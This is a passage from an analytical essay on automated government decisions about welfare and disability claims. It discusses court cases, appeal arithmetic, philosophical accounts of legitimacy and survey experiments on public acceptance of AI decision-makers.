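Publishing a program's assumptions works well when the program is built on formulas that specialists can test, but it would work less well for a language model, whose important assumptions nobody has written down. An agency could instead publish its instructions to the model and its test results for different kinds of claim. This would at least give claimants with unusual cases something to cite when they challenge a decision.

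In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a US federal court considered software that a school district used to rate teachers. The software, from a private company called SAS, estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. Teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. SAS treated its formula and code as trade secrets, so teachers couldn't check their ratings, and the district didn't verify them either. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce the ratings, despite having far more access than a teacher would get.

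The teachers claimed a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a protected job. The judge let this claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their separate claim that using the scores at all was irrational, so the district could have used an imperfect measure if teachers had been able to test it. He also thought SAS could keep its secrets, since a court could stop the district from basing dismissals on secret scores. The parties settled later that year, so no court issued a final ruling on the due process claim. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as they remained unverifiable.

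### When a correction affects everyone else

Even a Houston teacher who proved a mistake in their score might not get it corrected. Each teacher's score depended on the others, so correcting one meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which the district said would be very costly.

Disability claims don't usually depend on each other in this way, but a court that finds a fault in the agency's summaries has to decide what to do about thousands of past refusals. Sales notes that judges like to say the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but he has trouble finding a case where a court granted a remedy while expecting chaos. He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant and give the agency time to repair an otherwise useful system. For people who were refused and never sued, a fair order would also require the agency to find their files and decide them again.

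Even a favourable decision may not lead to payment. In the South African case, both sides agreed that 10% to 15% of successful applicants did not receive their grant in a given month.

### Review in place of a human first decision

The case for letting a machine decide first and having officials hear challenges is stronger than one might expect from the low number of challenges. The disability system described earlier refuses 40,000 of 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants and 10% of the rightly refused ones challenged the decision, officials would hear 4,200 cases. With their usual 8% error rate, they would correct 276 wrongful refusals and add 312 wrongful grants.

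That leaves 724 people without support they should have had. If officials decided every claim first, they would wrongly refuse 4,800 people, and nearly 3,500 of them would still lack support even with the same right of challenge. The machine also gives most people an answer at once. If an official takes three months to make a first decision and a review takes one month, a claimant whom the machine refuses could win her review and still get her money sooner.

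In this example, the outcome depends almost entirely on the machine's accuracy and very little on the right of challenge. If the machine instead wrongly refused a third of eligible people, roughly what the South African organisations allege about the databases, there would be about 20,000 wrongful refusals. Nine in ten of those people would have to bring a challenge for the outcome to be as good as with officials deciding first. In Australian aged care, requests for review came to less than 1% of assessments. People with a wrong result are presumably more likely than others to request a review, but nothing suggests that close to nine in ten do.

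People with the strongest disability claims may find it hardest to challenge a decision, because they may be too ill to gather evidence. The claimant in the example has a sister who can write letters for her, but only until next month. Consistency makes this problem worse if the system repeatedly makes errors about the same kind of person. It will wrongly refuse all of them, and few may have the help they need to object.

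A later hearing may not make up for an unlawful first decision. In *Calvin v Carr* (1979), a racehorse owner complained of an unfair hearing before racing stewards, and the Privy Council held that a full and fair appeal had cured the defect. But it declined to make this a general rule, and the stewards already had the power to decide. If a statute gives disability decisions to an officer and doesn't allow a computer to make them, an agency can't safely rely on appeals to supply the missing authority. Claimants who never appealed would never have had a lawful decision.

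A legislature that authorises automated decisions could make challenges much more effective by requiring safeguards that apply even when nobody objects. The agency could automatically send every doubtful refusal to an official and keep paying existing claimants until the official had decided. It would also need to treat successful challenges as evidence about the system and look for similar cases among people who didn't object. These measures cost money and would add some wrongful payments, but they may well be justified when a decision would stop the income someone lives on. If the legislature won't accept them, an official should decide each such case before payments stop.

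## Whether human authority makes decisions legitimate

Suppose a legislature authorises an AI system to decide disability claims alone, but requires truthful reasons, a prompt hearing before an official, and continued payments until that hearing. The agency has legal authority, and a wrongly refused claimant has a good chance of getting the mistake corrected. Many people would still feel a person should have made the decision. Whether they are right depends on what makes a public decision legitimate.

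"Legitimate" can mean that the state is entitled to have people, including those who lose, accept a decision, or that people do in fact accept it. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research in China in which respondents saw policies as more legitimate when they took a proper legal form, even a policy of censoring online speech. That is evidence of what people accept, but it doesn't show that the state was entitled to impose the censorship. Conversely, a taxpayer may resent a bill that is lawful, correct and well explained.

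### Lazar's duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that power over other people always needs justifying, because it threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their collective control over their society. Besides having a good purpose, those who govern must use power in the right way, under public rules that they apply consistently and that people can enforce against them. They must also be entitled to govern, which for Lazar means that the public has authorised them democratically, a requirement that a wise dictator fails however well he governs.

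Lazar then adds a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those who govern meet these standards. He imagines a town that lets a secret computer system pick 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. If nobody can check whether the system chose him, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority over you. So those who govern must be able to explain how they make decisions and who makes them.

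Officials owe an explanation of AI-assisted decisions mainly to the political community, because they act in everyone's name and with everyone's money. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether a trivial change in a file would reverse the result, which people shaped that result, and how those people's authority traces back to the public. The explanation need not describe the model's inner workings. An agency that uses a language model could test the effect of trivial changes by rewording a medical report and checking whether the result stays the same.

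One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a mysterious drug that works over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to show whether the drug works, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. Government often lacks all three. A disability agency could run decent tests of a system's accuracy, so the lack of trials may become less of a problem. But better testing won't give an agency that saves money by refusing claims the same interests as its claimants.

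A greater difficulty is that an agency could explain its system thoroughly to the public without telling a refused claimant anything about her sister's letter. Lazar accepts that explaining the system is sometimes enough, depending on what is at stake for the individual and how feasible a more detailed explanation is. Refusing someone the money she lives on is serious enough to call for an explanation of her own case.

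This account does not require a person to decide each claim. Lazar says algorithmic decisions could in principle meet the same demands as human ones.

### Calo and Citron on why agencies have power

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, start from the reason for having agencies. American agencies make rules, enforce them and settle disputes about them, although the Constitution gives those powers to separate branches of government. The usual defence is that the world is too complicated for Congress to manage, whereas agencies have expertise and can adapt as conditions change. An agency loses both advantages when it hands its decisions to software its staff can neither explain nor adjust, and Congress then has no more reason to rely on the agency than to hire the software company directly.

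The main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm instead of a visiting nurse's assessment to decide how much home care disabled people received. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded they had missed errors that the claimants' side had found. Michigan reviewed fraud findings that an automated system had made against unemployed people and reversed 64% of them.

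Most critics of automated decision systems want to restore the rights that claimants lost, such as notice and a hearing. Calo and Citron support this but think it may not be enough. Even if every claimant got a fair hearing, an agency that had automated everything might no longer have the expertise that justified giving it power.

They acknowledge that the cases that reach court are probably among the worst, and that most of the cases they discuss involve state agencies, not federal ones. They also accept that officials could become experts in their systems and build them to preserve discretion, though two decades of failures make them sceptical. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, is more hopeful. He expects responsible automation to advance the democratic values behind administrative law, though he again worries about a loss of empathy. Caputo thinks AI could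 make agencies easier to oversee, but he separates understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. A model that explains an agency's reasoning very well may help only with understanding those reasons.

The argument is powerful against an agency like the one in Arkansas. It doesn't show that an official must decide every claim, because a team that chooses, tests and can change a system may keep the expertise that Calo and Citron value. An officer who approves sixty recommendations a day without reading the files contributes no expertise, even though her name is on every decision. Calo and Citron want agencies to choose tools that strengthen the reasons for trusting agencies with power, and don't ask them to give up technology.

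### A credible second look

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean public recognition. He argues that a system can perform well and still provoke resistance if people can't see who wrote its rules, why those rules bind them, or how to get "a credible second look". This second look requires an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer who works to a published timetable, and a remedy that corrects the result and, where necessary, the rule behind it. The reviewer must have a right to see the records, including material about the model, and the organisation under review must not be able to withhold them.

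He warns that without these features, people learn from appeals that the process is only a performance. The South African grant appeal, which barred applicants from submitting new evidence, is a good example.

Although Lazar's subject is what the state is entitled to do, he also requires a way to challenge decisions, because limits on power achieve little if nobody can enforce them. The two accounts would disagree about an appeal body that looked impartial but never changed a decision. The public might accept it for years, but it would fail Lazar's test from the start.

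### Four ways to refuse the same claim

It is hard to judge from real cases whether human authority matters in itself, because agencies that remove the official often stop giving reasons and allowing appeals too. A hypothetical example can vary these three features separately. In it, four agencies refuse the same disability claim. Each has statutory permission to decide the way it does, and all four have the same error rate.

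| | The agency must answer for the decision, and the claimant can challenge it | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | An officer weighs the evidence and gives her real reasons. A tribunal can replace her decision. | An officer weighs the evidence and sends a one-line refusal that nobody can question. |
| **A machine decides** | A system applies published rules, and the letter gives the real reasons. A tribunal can replace the result. | A system sends a one-line refusal that nobody can question. |

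People who think human authority is only a means can point to one-line refusals. A claimant who gets one from an officer can't tell whether the officer weighed her sister's letter, disliked her surname or decided at random. Lazar holds that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. Even if the officer was conscientious, that doesn't help the claimant. On this view, she would be better off with a machine whose reasons she can read and whose decision a tribunal can replace.

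This suggests that answerability matters more than having a person decide, but human authority could still have some value of its own. One test is to compare refusals by an officer and a machine that both give real reasons and both face a tribunal. On the view that human authority is only a means, the two refusals are equally legitimate, and any remaining preference for the officer comes from doubts that the example rules out, such as a suspicion that the machine's reasons are invented or that the tribunal will defer to it.

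Someone who values human authority in itself can accept all this and still object. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that human decision-makers share their community's meanings and norms, whereas AI works by statistical inference and can't take part in the discussions through which a community governs itself. An officer who decides whether needing help to wash "substantially limits" daily life is interpreting a standard that she lives under too. She may need the same support one day, and she must be willing to sign the refusal. Together with the dignity argument, this gives the claimant a reason to want a decision from a fellow citizen even if the result, explanation and remedy would be the same.

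Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so they may apply a community's shared meanings quite well. The objection therefore has to rest on the officer's membership of the community rather than her skill. Abiri's own remedy also suggests that a person need not decide every case. He wants citizens to help write the principles that AI systems must follow, which would give the public authority over the rules and leave individual decisions to the machine.

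If a second model that was just as accurate replaced the tribunal in the example, many people who were comfortable with the first model would probably object. This is partly because nobody could then be held accountable for the refusal, since a model faces no consequences. Accountability therefore requires people somewhere in the process, but they don't have to make the first decision.

For most first decisions, the view that human authority is a means seems right. Like the dignity argument, the other view is stronger when the state is about to take away support that someone lives on. It is also stronger when the law leaves a real choice that somebody must make on the community's behalf. Even then, the value of a fellow citizen's judgement depends on whether she exercises it and whether the claimant can tell. Human authority can't make up for missing answerability, because without reasons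 or a way to challenge the decision, nobody can know that a person really made it.

All of this assumes that each agency had statutory permission, which good reasons and a fair tribunal can't replace.

### What welfare claimants accept

Experiments on public acceptance mostly find that people prefer some human involvement, but the strength of this preference varies widely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate.

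The most relevant recent evidence concerns welfare benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their preference between a public servant and an AI program from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely the AI. The researchers varied how much faster the AI was and how many more eligible people it wrongly rejected.

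When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the 1,462 participants in the British study slightly preferred the human, with an average answer of 45.4. The 739 who answered from their own point of view would accept about 5 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision a week sooner. In a US sample of 987, the 506 who answered for themselves would accept 2.4 points more for the same gain in speed.

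Within those averages, people who claim benefits were less willing than others to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the US study and 5.7 in the British one, which concerned Universal Credit. British participants who didn't claim Universal Credit also overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about everyone else were about right. These gaps are modest, but a government that relies on a general opinion poll will hear mostly from people who don't depend on the decision and who misjudge claimants' views.

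Dong and colleagues also told some British participants that a rejected claimant could seek redress from a human. These participants believed it, but their willingness to let AI decide didn't change significantly. The Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?*, reports that the information slightly increased trust.

### Separating the person from the procedure

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) found a much stronger preference for human involvement and for appeals. They gave 1,919 American job seekers eight choices, each between two hiring systems, and independently varied who decided, the error rate, and the applicant's options. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that people would choose a system.

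| Change | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
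| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

These applicants therefore valued having a human decision-maker about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued an appeal roughly half as much as a human decision-maker.

The value applicants placed on an appeal stayed nearly constant between error rates of 10% and 30%, well within the 5-point margin that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. If applicants valued appeals only as a way to correct errors, they should have valued them more when the system made more errors. The result fits the idea that people value a right of appeal partly for its own sake, but it could also mean that applicants doubted whether appeals to such an unreliable employer would work.

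Wang's and Dong's studies differ in design, so comparing them doesn't establish that job seekers care about appeals and benefit claimants don't. Wang's participants saw two systems side by side, often one with an appeal and one without, which makes a missing appeal easy to notice. Dong's participants either learned about the redress route or didn't, and never compared systems with and without one. Hiring is also a private decision, and a rejected applicant can try another employer, whereas someone refused a disability benefit has nowhere else to apply.

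*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a British experiment on decisions about visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally increased acceptance but had less effect on whether people thought the process fair. When officials had substantial discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred less human input, perhaps because they didn't trust officials to use that discretion evenly. Accuracy, lower cost, transparency and an appeals system raised both acceptance and perceived fairness. Adding people did little to make up for a system's inaccuracy or expense. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, said cost and accuracy seemed to influence respondents more than concerns about "humans in the loop".

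*For Me or Against Me?* independently varied whether a decision favoured the participant and whether AI or a human made it, and found that the outcome affected how fair people thought AI was compared with a human. Surveys that ask about automation in general and don't specify the outcome may therefore poorly predict how refused claimants will react.

### Acceptance of a human who changes nothing

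Wang's results weakly suggest that people will accept human involvement that doesn't help them. When AI screens applicants first, no human sees those it rejects, so the human can't help a qualified person whom the software has turned away. Yet this arrangement was only 3 points less popular than one in which a human decides on every application, and the gap didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Many respondents seem not to have considered which applications the human would see, although the human does still make a difference to applicants who pass the screening.

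Earlier psychology studies found similar effects. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could have their say, even when it was too late to change the decision. They also cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if the changes allowed were too small to improve them much. But in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment on loan decisions, adding a human supervisor made no difference to how fair people thought the process was.

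An agency could put an officer's name on every letter, give her four minutes per file, and still gain much of the acceptance that a real human decision would bring. In the experiments by Wang and by Dong, participants weren't told how long the human would spend on a case or how easily she could overrule the software. A useful next study would describe the same arrangement to two groups, telling one only that "an officer decides" and the other that the officer approves sixty recommendations a day and needs a manager's signature to reject one.

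If acceptance fell sharply in the second group, the acceptance in the first would be weak support for the state's entitlement. Lazar compares public authorisation to consent, which has doubtful moral force when people don't know what they are consenting to. Acceptance of a refusal has the same weakness when people accept it because they wrongly believe that somebody considered their case.
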